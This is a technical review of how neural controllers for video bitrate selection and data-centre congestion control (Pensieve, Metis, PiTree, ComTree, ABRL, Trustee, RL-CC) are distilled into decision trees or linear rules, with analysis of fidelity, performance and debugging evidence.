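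The average loss was less than 3% for all three controllers. A tree with 100 leaves made each decision in under a millisecond, and added 0.6% to the size of the page and about 10 milliseconds to its loading time. A tree with 2,000 leaves added only 13% to the page's size.

Fidelity was much lower than these losses suggest. The trees chose the same bitrate as their teachers 80% of the time for RobustMPC, 82% for HotDASH and 90% for Pensieve. The RobustMPC tree lost hardly any quality despite disagreeing with its teacher on one chunk in five, presumably because either bitrate would usually have been fine. In the extended study, the Pensieve tree's median bitrate was 2.6% lower than the network's, and its penalties for freezes and changes in quality were slightly smaller, so the tree was a little more cautious.

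The clip's top bitrate is 4,300 kbps, and many home connections now run at tens of thousands, so a controller could do well by always choosing that bitrate. For the extended study, Meng and colleagues therefore made a second video with bitrates up to 40,000 kbps and added four sets of faster connections, including 4G on high-speed trains. The average loss stayed under 3%.

QoE can be negative, which makes ratios meaningless, so the scores in the extended study were first rescaled to have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An average loss of 3% is therefore about three hundredths of a standard deviation, which is small but not the same as 3% of a viewer's original score.

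Meng and colleagues also tested the tree on real networks. In February 2020, a laptop in each of three settings loaded the high-bitrate video from a server in Beijing, 100 times with the original controller and 100 times with the tree, for a total of more than 50 hours of playback. Two of the settings used broadband, in Shenyang and Hangzhou, and the third used China Mobile's 4G network. The tree's median score was at least 98% of the original's on every network and with every version of QoE. The published figures are for the tree copied from RobustMPC. Meng and colleagues report similar results for the trees copied from the other two controllers but don't give the numbers. The player loaded the same video repeatedly with no viewers, so this was not a live trial.

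### How much of the gain survives

The loss was even smaller in the Metis tests, staying under 0.6% when Meng and colleagues played video over both 250 mobile and 205 broadband network recordings. On a 1,200 kbps connection, Pensieve added 9.36 seconds to the page's loading time, while the tree added 60 milliseconds. The tree also cut the controller's extra memory, measured against a player that always fetches the lowest bitrate, by a factor of 4.0 on average and 6.6 at the peak.

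A given loss matters more when the network's gain over the controller it is compared with is smaller. Meng and colleagues report a 14% gain for Pensieve in the Metis tests. If the older controller scores 100, Pensieve scores 114 and the tree about 113.3, so the tree keeps around 95% of the gain. The original PiTree paper reports a 30% gain for Pensieve over RobustMPC. A tree that loses 3% of 130 scores about 126 and keeps 87% of the gain. HotDASH improves on Pensieve by 17%, and by the same calculation its tree keeps about four fifths of that. These figures are rough because the papers average their scores in different ways.

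*Beyond Interpretability* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison by a different Tsinghua team, raises doubts about the gain itself. The team trained controllers on American broadband recordings and tested them on four other sets, using the simplest version of QoE. Two of those sets come from Puffer, a Stanford service that streams live television. The team's own method, ComTree, also copies Pensieve but searches for the best possible small tree instead of growing one greedily.

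| Recorded connections | Pensieve | PiTree's copy of Pensieve | ComTree's copy of Pensieve | RobustMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway 3G | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Oboe | 2.10 | 2.08 | 2.11 | 2.16 |
| Puffer, October | −0.13 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Puffer, February | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.71 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.10 |

On the first two sets, the PiTree tree scored within 0.02 of the network, which supports the earlier results. On the Puffer recordings, the network did far worse than the trees distilled from it. Its scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 12.67 in the October set against 2.36 for the PiTree tree. A chunk can earn at most 4.3, so swings that large almost certainly come from very long freezes in some sessions. It is less clear why the trees avoided these freezes. Jia and colleagues suggest that a small tree keeps the main logic of the network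 and smooths out the rest.

RobustMPC's results, in the last column, weaken the case for copying Pensieve. RobustMPC needs no training, yet it beat Pensieve on three of the four sets and came within 0.01 of the PiTree tree on average. A service could convert RobustMPC into a tree instead, as PiTree also does, and avoid training a network. Pensieve was well ahead in the 2017 tests, but the conditions differed, and all four sets here were unfamiliar to the network. Jia and colleagues also found that the PiTree tree did worse than both RobustMPC and a simple buffer rule in one case, on fast 5G connections.

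ComTree's search shows how small these trees can be. Trying every possible tree on Pensieve's 25 inputs is infeasible because the data contain 704,661 possible yes-or-no tests. Jia and colleagues first fitted boosted trees to the data and repeatedly dropped the least useful inputs and cut-offs until accuracy began to fall, which left 40 to 60 tests. An exact search then minimised the share of wrong actions plus 0.0005 for each leaf, so each extra leaf had to correct at least one more example in 2,000. The resulting tree used about a fifth as many nodes as the PiTree tree and only four different inputs.

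The search can also list every tree that scores nearly as well as the best one. Jia and colleagues examined about 160,000 such trees, nearly all with 19 to 21 leaves. All of them agreed with the teacher on between 90.6% and 90.9% of the examples, yet their QoE differed by up to 0.12 on the October Puffer recordings, about a sixth of the PiTree tree's score there. Fidelity is therefore almost no help in choosing among them, and an engineer would do better to test each candidate by playing some video with it.

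### Facebook's linear rule

The strongest evidence from real viewers comes from ABRL, a controller that is not a tree. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes how Pensieve's lead author built it with engineers at Facebook for the company's web video player.

Facebook's videos do not all come in the same six bitrates, and some have only a standard and a high-definition version, so ABRL's network scores one version at a time. Its inputs are the predicted bandwidth, the buffer level and the file size of the next chunk in that version, and its output is a priority. The player then compares the priorities of all available versions. The team trained the network in a simulator on more than 100,000 recordings from real viewing sessions.

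They also had to decide what to reward. They wanted to beat Facebook's existing hand-tuned controller on both picture quality and stalls, and no single set of weights in a score expresses that goal. So they ran an automatic search over the weights, which trained a network for each candidate set, measured its picture quality and stalls, and used the results to choose which weights to try next. For the live test, they picked from the policies that reduced stalls the most.

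Then they replaced the network with a formula. When they plotted the learned policy, the boundaries between one bitrate and the next were nearly straight lines, so they fitted a straight-line rule:

1. Pick random pairs of predicted bandwidth $x$ and buffer level $o$.
2. For each pair, offer the network a range of evenly spaced file sizes and average the sizes, weighted by the probability that the network gives to each. If it gives 60% to a chunk of 1.0 megabytes and 40% to one of 1.5, the intended size is 1.2.
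3. Find the three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ that make $ax + bo + c$ match the intended sizes as closely as possible, by least squares.

The player computes $ax + bo + c$ and fetches the largest version below the result, so the distilled student has only three adjustable numbers. Random sampling is enough because there are only two inputs to cover. A tree that splits on one input at a time would have needed many tests to approximate the sloping boundaries. The formula also gives a target size, which works for a video with any set of bitrates, while a tree trained on one video's six bitrates is harder to reuse.

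In simulation, the simpler rule's average stall rate was 0.8% worse than the network's, and its picture quality was 0.6% lower. At the 95th percentile, where stalls are frequent, its stall rate was 8.9% worse, so viewers with the worst connections were affected most. The team accepted this because engineers could understand the formula well enough to check it before release, and because it was easier to maintain.

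The live test compared the translated formula, not the network, with the existing controller for a week, over more than 30 million viewing sessions worldwide. The average bitrate rose by 1.6% and stalls fell by 0.4%. On connections slower than 500 kbps, the bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. People also watched for 0.2% longer.

The 0.8% loss comes from simulation and the 0.4% gain from live viewers, so they are not directly comparable. But if the simulated loss carried over to live viewing, the network itself would have cut stalls by about 1.2%, and the translation would have lost two thirds of that reduction, along with about a quarter of the gain in bitrate. The share lost is much larger than in the Metis tests, mainly because there was less to gain. Mao and colleagues explain that people who watch on Facebook's website mostly have good connections, on laptops and desktops,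 while earlier studies concentrated on mobile and unstable networks.

Mao and colleagues tried training a linear policy directly by reinforcement learning, but it failed to beat the existing controller. The three-number linear formula they fitted to the network did beat it. This agrees with the view that networks help because they are easier to train. However, they concede that when the form of a simple policy is already fixed, searching directly for its numbers, with the same kind of method they used for the reward weights, is currently more practical than reinforcement learning. In that case, the network was mainly useful for showing the engineers that a linear rule would be good enough.

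### Trees in commercial players

No known report describes a distilled bitrate tree running in a commercial player. PiTree's extended version has a co-author from Kuaishou, a large Chinese short-video company, but it leaves large-scale deployment to future work. Jia and colleagues put their tree into dash.js and played video over public Wi-Fi, where it scored higher than Pensieve, but they tested each controller in only three five-minute sessions. Companies don't always publish what their players run, so a tree could be in service without outsiders knowing.

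A commercial trial of a tree might need to be as large as Facebook's test, which found a 1.6% improvement in bitrate and took millions of sessions to measure stalls to a fraction of a percent. For viewers with good connections, a tree that performs 2% or 3% worse than its teacher could easily wipe out a gain of that size, and a test with 50 hours of video would be far too small to detect the loss. The case for a tree is better on slow mobile connections, where a good controller has more to gain and a ten-second download does the most harm. Facebook ran its trial on the website instead, because engineers can update a web page faster than a mobile app.

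## Finding and repairing faults by reading the tree

An engineer who can read a bitrate tree should be able to find and fix its faults. The Metis team tried this on the tree they distilled from Pensieve, and their account is detailed enough to show which steps the tree helped with.

### Two missing bitrates

Meng and colleagues began by counting how often Pensieve chose each of its six bitrates on recorded connections. It hardly ever chose 1,200 or 2,850 kbps. A controller can have a good reason to avoid the lowest or highest bitrate, for example if all the connections are fast, but it is harder to think of a reason to skip one in between.

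They then played a 1,000-second video over links with fixed speeds from 300 to 4,500 kbps. A 3,000 kbps link delivers roughly 2,850 kbps of video, so the best policy there is to fetch every chunk at 2,850 kbps. Pensieve chose that bitrate for 0.4% of the chunks. Otherwise it switched between 1,850 kbps, which let the buffer fill, and 4,300 kbps, which drained it, and the tree reproduced this switching.

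Swinging between bitrates lowers the QoE score, which penalises every change in quality. Four chunks at 4,300 kbps and six at 1,850 kbps carry about as much data as ten at 2,850 kbps, so in the simplest version of QoE both sequences score about 28 points for picture quality. But moving up and back down once subtracts 4.9 points, and switching more often subtracts more.

Three older controllers (a buffer rule, a throughput rule and RobustMPC) all settled on 2,850 kbps. Pensieve's fault also appeared on a 1,300 kbps link, where it did less damage. Pensieve scored 0.983 on that link, below the buffer rule (1.050) but above the throughput rule (0.904) and RobustMPC (0.803).

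Meng and colleagues looked for the cause in the probabilities the network assigns to each bitrate. On the 3,000 kbps link, the network gave the best bitrate a very low probability and didn't strongly favour either of the neighbouring two. They offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning strengthens choices that have already worked, so a network that finds four good bitrates early in training may stop trying the other two. Or training may never have included a steady 3,000 kbps link. The tree can't show which explanation is right, because it records what the network does, not how it was trained.

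To repair the network, an engineer would have to add a penalty for neglecting bitrates to the reward and train again for hours or days, and the repair might not work. Engineers can repair the tree more quickly, by changing the table of situations and chosen bitrates that they fit it to. Meng and colleagues duplicated the examples with the two neglected bitrates until each bitrate made up about 1% of the data, then fitted the tree again. A leaf takes the most common action among its examples, so with the extra copies the neglected bitrates became the output of some leaves. On recorded mobile connections, the new tree scored about 1% higher than the network on average and 4% higher at the 75th percentile.

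The gain is small, and only operators who run the tree benefit, because the neural network still has the fault. The repair also requires the teacher to have chosen the right bitrate at least occasionally. If Pensieve had never picked 2,850 kbps, there would have been no examples of that choice to duplicate.

Nobody found this fault by following the tree's splits or fixed it by changing one. Counting choices and trying fixed links only requires running the network. Meng and colleagues credit an earlier report of the same problem, *Cracking Open the Black Box* (Dethise, 2019), which examined a neural bitrate controller with interpretability tools and a systematic search through its inputs, without converting it to a tree. The tree added the table of examples and a refit that takes under a minute. That benefit comes from copying the network rather than from the tree's form, because an engineer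 could rebalance the same table and train a small network on it.

### A redesign suggested by the top splits

In another experiment, reading the splits led to a change in the network. The top two levels of Pensieve's tree test only the bitrate of the last chunk, and the buffer, throughput and download time appear lower down. Meng and colleagues concluded that the last bitrate was especially important, so they fed it directly into the output layer while still passing it through the hidden layers with the other inputs, as in the original.

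Both versions were trained on the same data. The redesigned network scored 5.1% higher on average on the test recordings, and it reached the original's score 550,000 training rounds sooner, saving 23 hours. The two designs can represent the same policies, so the change presumably made a good policy easier to find.

This is a better result than the 1% from oversampling, but it doesn't show that the tree had found the right input. A tree-fitting algorithm puts the split that best separates the teacher's actions at the top. Since every change of quality lowers the score, a sensible controller often repeats its last choice, and the last bitrate would predict the next one well whatever else the network was doing. Meng and colleagues report no run in which they gave another input, such as the buffer, the same direct connection, so it is hard to tell whether the gain came from using the input the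 tree put at the top or from adding a shorter path to the output. An engineer might also have guessed from the scoring formula that the last bitrate matters.

Meng and colleagues accept that a tree can misrepresent its network, but they expect operators to spot such errors easily because the trees are concise. They didn't test this with operators, and their Pensieve tree has 200 leaves.

### A sensible edit that made things worse

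Jia and colleagues, who developed ComTree, tried to correct a much smaller tree by hand. They ran PiTree with its default settings on American broadband recordings, which averaged 1.31 megabits per second (Mbps), and got a tree with 31 leaves, a depth of eight and 14 different inputs. It beat the older rules on broadband but fell behind them on 5G recordings, which averaged 347 Mbps.

Jia and colleagues read the tree and reasonably concluded that it was too cautious and moved to the higher bitrates too late. They removed one test on the right-hand side and made the tree choose the top bitrate whenever the buffer held more than about 14 seconds. The table gives the average QoE per chunk, where 4.3 is the maximum.

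| Recorded connections | Buffer rule | RobustMPC | PiTree tree | PiTree tree after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American broadband | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 5G | 3.99 | 4.12 | 3.81 | 3.77 |

The edit slightly lowered the score on both networks, though the team had expected a clear gain on 5G. They blame the tree's complexity but don't explain what went wrong inside it.

On the 5G recordings, the edited tree's score had a standard deviation of about 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. The connections were so fast that they made no difference, so the tree must have made equivalent choices every time, and it lost points only by raising the bitrate slowly or switching between bitrates. Reaching the top bitrate sooner and staying there can only help on such connections, so the edit probably changed some choice that the team didn't intend to change. A split that looks unnecessary may be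 the one that sends the player to a higher bitrate two chunks later. A reader can follow one decision through a 31-leaf tree in seconds, but an edit changes a whole sequence of decisions, and predicting that sequence means working through the video by hand, chunk by chunk.

### Letting language models choose the clearest tree

Jia and colleagues concluded that engineers need trees they can both trace and understand as a whole. ComTree generates many trees that perform about equally well and keeps the clearest.

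Its search scores each tree by its share of wrong actions plus 0.0005 per leaf, and keeps every tree within 5% of the lowest score. For example, if the best tree gets 9.1% of the examples wrong with 20 leaves, its score is 0.101, and any tree scoring up to 0.106 qualifies. The search can find every qualifying tree because it calculates a lower bound on the score of each partial tree and drops the partial tree only if that bound is already too high. Trees are limited to six questions on any path from root to leaf.

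The choice among these trees is a knockout tournament, with two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as judges:

1. Shuffle the trees, pair them up, and write each one as Python code.
2. Ask both models which tree in each pair is easier to comprehend.
3. Remove a tree only if both models prefer its rival. If they disagree, keep both.
4. Repeat with the survivors. If a round removes nothing, pair each tree with its other neighbour, and stop if that removes nothing either.

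Narrowing down the 64 candidate trees took 12 to 18 rounds. The models disagreed more as the remaining trees became more alike, and some runs ended with a group of trees they couldn't separate. The winning tree uses three inputs: the buffer, the last bitrate and the last throughput. The tree with the best score uses four, and PiTree's uses 14.

The models' judgments were more consistent than chance would produce, but a developer's favourite could easily land in a different part of the ranking each time. When Jia and colleagues ran the tournament twice, half of the 64 candidates moved by no more than 10 places. If both rankings were random, half would move by no more than about 19 places.

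The test also involved no developers, so the models' consistency doesn't show that people would agree with them. In some versions, the prompt told the models that developers look for few layers, familiar inputs such as buffer and throughput, and the same input throughout a layer or branch. When Jia and colleagues analysed the models' reasons, the most common were depth, consistent inputs within a layer, overall organisation and intuitive inputs, which is close to the list in the prompt. That list may be a good description of what developers want, but the models' answers can't confirm it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the models' judgments and human ones is unknown, and that measuring it would take large experiments with people who know video streaming.

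Their test of whether clearer trees are easier to improve has a similar weakness. They used a language model in place of an engineer, giving it one of three trees, a sample 5G recording, the scoring formula, and a request to adapt the tree to the faster network. After the edits, ComTree's clearest tree scored highest, followed by the ComTree tree that had scored best before the edits, and then PiTree's. This matches the order of clarity that the method predicts. The clearest tree scored 4.16, above RobustMPC's 4.12.

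But the task is nearly trivial. The prompt gives the slowest speed in the new environment as 64 Mbps, about 15 times the video's top bitrate, so an editor only has to notice that a one-line program that always fetches 4,300 kbps would score close to the maximum. With three trees, the predicted order would also occur by chance one time in six. A more convincing test would use a network where the right edit isn't obvious, such as an unsteady mobile connection, and ask several engineers to make it.

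### Trustee and its trust report

Sometimes people build a tree only to check whether the original model should be in service, with no intention of running or editing the tree. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced Trustee, which builds trees for this purpose from any kind of trained model and a set of input data.

Trustee fits a tree to a random 30% of the data, finds the examples where the tree and the model disagree, adds those examples to the data again with the model's answers, and repeats this 50 times. It keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, which is the right measure for an audit. It then prunes the tree in an unusual way, ranking the branches by how many examples pass through them and keeping only the top few, typically ten. This lets the user decide in advance how much to read. In the case where Jacobs and colleagues compared pruning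 methods, this one kept about as much fidelity as the cost-complexity pruning in Metis.

The whole procedure runs ten times, and Trustee returns the tree that agrees best with the other nine. When Jacobs and colleagues switched off this selection step and ran Trustee 50 times on the same model, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the others on only about 80% of inputs. Someone reading one of those few trees would have got a different account of the model.

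The trust report that comes with the tree supports three checks. If a handful of inputs decides almost everything, the model may have learned a shortcut. If accuracy doesn't fall after an engineer removes the most important inputs and retrains the model, the data probably contain many accidental clues. The report also plots the values of the important inputs, so someone who knows real traffic can judge whether they look realistic. A specialist still has to investigate each suspicion.

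Most of the published cases involve classifiers that label network traffic, not controllers that make a sequence of decisions. In one, a neural network distinguished encrypted VPN traffic from ordinary traffic almost perfectly, using the first 784 bytes of each session. The tree that Trustee extracted from it gave the same answer on every test case with three splits, each on a single byte. Most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the others had, which shifted the later bytes. The neural network could therefore tell the two groups apart by how the files had been recorded.

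Jacobs and colleagues then tested the tree's explanation by overwriting the three bytes in the VPN samples with values from ordinary traffic. If the network worked like the tree, it would now misclassify every VPN sample, but its accuracy did not change. Accuracy fell to about 50% only when they scrambled the first 128 bytes. The tree had correctly shown that the network relied on the recording format, but it had found only one of many such clues, and the network could do without it. Although the tree had perfect fidelity on the recorded data, it was not a reliable guide to what the network would do once the data changed.

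A classifier trained on a popular public data set recognised the Heartbleed attack, which makes a server leak the contents of its memory, by the size of the server's largest reply and by long gaps between packets. The gaps occurred because the recorded attackers never closed their connections. Jacobs and colleagues made 1,000 new attacks that did close them, and the classifier caught none. An intrusion detector that scored 0.999 on the same data set relied on a counter in each packet that depends on the sender's operating system and distance. This worked because the recorded attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside. When Jacobs and colleagues tried the detector on their own campus traffic, it missed all 1,344 denial-of-service attempts in the sample.

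In both cases, reading the tree raised a suspicion that a new experiment then confirmed. This is much stronger evidence than the tree's readability alone.

### Trustee's verdict on Pensieve

Jacobs and colleagues also applied Trustee to Pensieve. They report a fidelity of 0.99 and a potential weakness in Pensieve on connections unlike those it was trained on. The 0.99 isn't comparable with the 84.3% of decisions on which Metis's tree matched Pensieve, because Trustee measures agreement differently and its high figures can come from trees that haven't been pruned.

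The same group made a stronger claim in January 2025. In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues reviewed nine trained models from eight networking papers, including Pensieve, and judged that none was credible. They define a credible model as one that works in new settings and that people understand well enough to predict when it will fail. They trace every failure to the training data. The article is an editorial that was not peer reviewed, and they say that their method has mainly dealt with supervised learning, where a model labels fixed examples. Pensieve's choices affect what it sees next, but Trustee samples from a fixed data set and doesn't run the tree to find out where the tree's mistakes lead.

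Still, ComTree's comparison independently supports the verdict, since Pensieve did so badly on the Puffer recordings. But the PiTree tree copied from Pensieve did not collapse there, so an engineer who read the tree to decide whether the network was safe would not have found the fault. The tree copied the network's mistake with the missing bitrates, but apparently not here. An auditor can't know in advance which will happen, so they have to test the network itself under the difficult conditions too.

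### Whether people can use these trees

Most of the evidence on how well people read these trees comes from participants who weren't responsible for any system. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave 15 people a tree, a list of rules and a very simple network for balancing a pole on a cart, and asked them to work out what each would do. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees*, online participants with a tree answered about one more prediction question correctly than those with a description in words. Participants also found a tree easier to use than a program, which is a drawback for the bitrate trees because engineers ship them as long chains of program statements.

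Both studies test whether people can trace a decision. Debugging also requires noticing that something is missing or wrong and predicting the effect of a change. The cooking-game study of Paleja and colleagues came closer to testing this, since its participants edited their teammate's tree, but those trees were tiny and the editors were not engineers. Kohler and colleagues edited their tree programs to correct Atari agents that had learned the wrong goal. They had built the trees themselves, so this shows that an expert can make such a repair but is little evidence about whether an operator who receives the tree from someone else could.

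No published experiment appears to have had network engineers look for or repair faults in a distilled controller both with and without the tree. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) noted that a well-known method for growing tree policies was claimed to be readable but had not been tested on people. In 2022, Jacobs and colleagues called for studies with network operators. In 2026, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* still listed user studies as future work, including studies of which measure of tree size tracks human understanding. Clinicians have reviewed treatment policies, but they were judging whether the policies made medical sense, not debugging software.

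Trees might also teach engineers something new about their own field. In *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)* (2023), Willinger, Gupta and colleagues hoped that experts would learn strategies from trees extracted by Trustee, but said they knew of no case where this had happened. The closest example in networking is probably the redesign of Pensieve, where the tree's top splits led to a better neural network, though not to a new rule that a person could apply.

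If people do better with trees but prefer words, a written explanation could be generated from a tree. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils an agent into a tree, then uses a language model to describe the agent's behaviour from it. Errors in how the tree represents the agent carry over into the description, and readers no longer have the splits to check it against.

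It would not be hard to test directly whether the tree helps engineers find and repair faults. Researchers could plant a known fault in a bitrate controller, such as a bitrate it never chooses, and give some engineers the tree and others only a log of the controller's decisions. They could time how long each group takes to find the fault, and play video through every repaired version to see whether the repair worked.

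## Fitting data-centre traffic control into a network card

A network card in a data centre has about two microseconds to make a decision, whereas a bitrate controller makes one every few seconds. Engineers at NVIDIA, which makes such cards, had a neural network that controlled traffic well in simulation, but no version of it could run fast enough on the card. They therefore converted it into decision trees. The result, RL-CC, is one of the few distilled tree controllers to have run on real network hardware.

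### Sending without filling the queue

Congestion occurs when data reach a switch faster than the switch can pass them on. The excess waits in a queue, which delays every packet behind it. When the queue is full, the switch drops packets and the senders must resend them. To avoid this, each sender keeps adjusting its rate. The computer's main processor traditionally did this work, but many data centres now use remote direct memory access (RDMA), where the network cards move data between the memories of two machines without involving the processors. The rule for adjusting the rate then has to run on the card.

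Engineers wrote the common traffic-control rules by hand. DCQCN slows a flow (one connection) when switches mark its packets to warn of a growing queue, while Swift compares each flow's delay with a target. Experts must tune the parameters of both, and one setting may not suit all the traffic. The operators of the deep-learning cluster described in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) turned DCQCN off because they found no parameters that worked for both their training traffic and their storage traffic. They prevented congestion by tuning other parts of the network.

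RL-CC runs a separate copy of the same policy for each flow. Each copy receives its flow's current and past rates, its own previous actions and the round-trip time (RTT), the time a packet takes to reach the receiver and return. It isn't given the number of other flows sharing the link. Its action multiplies the flow's rate, so an output of 1.1 raises the rate by 10%.

Fuhrer and colleagues trained the policy with this reward:

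$$r_t = -\left(\text{target} - \max(I_t - \beta,\,0)\,\sqrt{\text{rate}_t}\right)^2$$

Here $I_t$ is the RTT inflation, the measured round-trip time divided by the round-trip time in an empty network. The engineers set the target to 0.064 and $\beta$ to 1.5. A flow earns the best possible reward, zero, when the product of $I_t - 1.5$ and the square root of its rate equals 0.064.

This reward favours an equal split. Flows that wait in the same queue have roughly the same inflation, so their rewards can all be zero only if their rates are equal. Suppose two flows share a link, and measure their rates as fractions of the link's speed. If each gets half, the reward is zero at an inflation of about 1.59, because 0.09 × √0.5 is about 0.064. If one flow has 80% of the link and the other 20% at the same inflation, the product is 0.08 for the first and 0.04 for the second, so training pushes the first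 to slow down and the second to speed up.

A 1989 analysis argued that multiplying rates both to speed up and to slow down never makes them fair, because two flows that both multiply their rates by 1.1 keep the same ratio between them. Most hand-written rules therefore add a fixed amount when the network is clear and multiply only to slow down. RL-CC avoids the problem because its multiplier depends on the flow's own rate.

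With $N$ flows at their fair share, the average inflation should be

$$\mathbb{E}[I] = \text{target}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{N}{\text{line rate}}} + \beta$$

where the line rate is the full speed of the link. Taking that speed as 1, the formula gives an inflation of 2.0 for 64 flows and 4.4 for 2,048. In simulation, the latency with the finished trees was 12.0 microseconds for 64 flows and 27.4 for 2,048, which is an increase by almost the same factor.

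The two constants, $\beta$ and the target, let engineers choose the trade-off between throughput and delay. Packets sometimes collide by chance and wait even when the link has spare capacity, and $\beta$ keeps the policy from slowing down for these small delays. A higher target increases both throughput and delay. When the target was too low, the policy pushed the queue towards nearly empty and became unstable.

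### A processor without floating point

A round trip in an RDMA network takes about 10 microseconds, so Fuhrer and colleagues allowed about 2 microseconds to change the rate after a round-trip time measurement arrived. DCQCN and Swift both meet this limit. The researchers used NVIDIA's ConnectX-6Dx card, whose programmable processors have only hundreds of bytes of memory, no floating-point arithmetic and no library for the functions that neural networks use. The original neural network had 2,753 weights, and its recurrent layer had to store another 32 numbers for each flow.

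The team first tried to shrink the network by rounding its weights to integers, replacing its functions with lookup tables and training smaller versions. A decision still took about 450 microseconds, enough time for a 100-gigabit link to carry 5.6 megabytes. Replacing the recurrent layer with a window of past inputs left a feed-forward network with one hidden layer and cut the time to 17 microseconds. Decision trees cut it further, to 0.9 microseconds.

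Fuhrer and colleagues describe this as a 500-fold speedup from distilling the network into trees, but that figure includes the gain from dropping the recurrent layer, which made the controller about 26 times faster. The trees made it another 19 times faster. They learned from the resulting feed-forward network, so the conversion did not have to copy a recurrent memory.

Following Metis, the team first tried a single decision tree, but a tree small enough for the card's memory performed poorly. They switched to boosted trees, with at most 10 trees of depth four. Together, the trees have at most 160 leaves and need at most 40 tests per decision, and the whole calculation takes no more than 150 operations. The team trained them by behaviour cloning on data from the neural network's own runs, without extra rounds in which the trees generate the states.

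The policy probably had few inputs, which would make it easier to approximate with such small trees. One example command in the public training code, NVlabs' *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, gives the policy two numbers per step and a history of two steps, or four inputs in total.

The trees copied the neural network almost perfectly in simulation, where both controllers had the same 2-microsecond delay. They matched its goodput at 64, 512 and 2,048 flows, and the latencies differed by less than 1.5%. Goodput here is the rate of useful data, excluding retransmitted packets, as a share of the link's speed.

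### What happened on real cards

The team then ran all three controllers on seven cards connected to one switch, with many flows sending to one receiver.

| Controller | Decision time (µs) | Goodput, 16 flows | Goodput, 64 flows | Goodput, 128 flows | Packets lost per flow, 64 flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 450 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 60,000 |
| Feed-forward network | 17 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 60,000 |
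| Boosted trees | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 1.59 |

With 16 flows, the trees were slightly worse than either network, and no controller lost any packets. The claim of a "negligible effect" on quality therefore fits the simulation better than this test. With 64 flows, the networks lost almost two thirds of their goodput and the trees lost none. The feed-forward network was 26 times faster than the recurrent one but did no better, so extra speed didn't help here until the controller was fast enough for 64 flows.

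How quickly a controller must react depends on the traffic and the algorithm. With 16 flows, a delay of 450 microseconds did no visible harm. In their paper on *PCM*, a system for writing congestion rules that work on cards from several makers, Khalilov, Schneider and colleagues (2026) simulated eight senders sharing a receiver to test how late Swift could react. The flows shared the link almost equally with 36 microseconds between reactions, but at 291 microseconds the split was clearly unequal and the slowest flow took 11% longer. So 17 microseconds isn't too slow for every controller. In NVIDIA's test, the delays may have added up because each card had to make decisions for several flows.

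### Against DCQCN and Swift

Fuhrer and colleagues ran the main comparison on 64 machines with 100-gigabit links, in four racks joined by two further switches. The policy had trained only in a simulated network with a single switch. They compared it with NVIDIA's official DCQCN and with their own version of Swift, because no official one was available.

When many machines sent to one receiver, DCQCN had slightly higher goodput, but RL-CC had much lower latency. When every machine sent to every other, RL-CC beat DCQCN on both measures in every test. It also lost the fewest packets, or tied for the fewest, in all the tests:

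| Packets lost per flow | DCQCN | Swift | RL-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many to one, 128 flows | 886.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Many to one, 4,096 flows | 25.7 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| All to all, 64 flows | 225.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All to all, 2,048 flows | 26.7 | 6.5 | 1.2 |

Even DCQCN's worst figure, 886 lost packets, is less than 0.1% of the traffic. A flow with 1/128 of a 100-gigabit link sends about 6 gigabytes in the 60-second test, which is more than a million packets.

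Another test measured how quickly the controllers react when 50 or 100 short flows suddenly start while four long ones are running on the seven-card network. RL-CC made room for the short flows fastest and recovered best after they ended. In a standard benchmark where all the machines exchange messages and wait for each other, RL-CC had the lowest latency at every message size except 32 bytes, where it slowed down unnecessarily.

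The cluster that Fuhrer and colleagues call live was a test bed, because they generated the traffic themselves, with continuous 64-kilobyte writes lasting 30 or 60 seconds. Real data centres carry a mix of storage, computing and other traffic for months. The comparison also left out HPCC, a strong hand-written rule that reads queue lengths directly from the switches, because the cluster's switches couldn't supply them.

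### Nine probes

To find out what the policy had learned, Fuhrer and colleagues didn't read the trees. They fed in nine combinations of artificial values for the previous and current state of the network and recorded the multiplier that came out:

| Previous state | Now under-used | Now on target | Now congested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-used | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| On target | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
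| Congested | 1.15 | 1.07 | 0.94 |

The policy speeds up when the network has room and slows down when it is congested, but its response also depends on the previous state. When congestion has just appeared, the policy cuts the rate by 10% or 11%, but if the congestion continues, it cuts by only 6%. DCQCN, by contrast, cuts harder as the warnings continue. If the network was under-used a moment ago and is now on target, RL-CC cuts its rate by 8%. Fuhrer and colleagues interpret this as anticipation, since the other flows have probably been speeding up too and the queue is about to grow.

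They suggest that designers of hand-written rules could learn from this, but they didn't build a rule from the nine numbers and test it. The same probe would work on the neural network, so the trees weren't needed to produce the table. Converting RL-CC to boosted trees made it faster but, as usual with such trees, not easier to read.

### Scheduling flows with AuTO

AuTO, the other data-centre system that Meng and colleagues converted with Metis, has more time for each decision. It is designed to make transfers finish sooner. One neural network gives each long flow a priority, a rate limit and a path, while another sets the thresholds that sort short flows into queues. AuTO takes 62 milliseconds on average to make a decision about a long flow. Short flows would finish before such a decision arrived, so AuTO can schedule only long flows individually.

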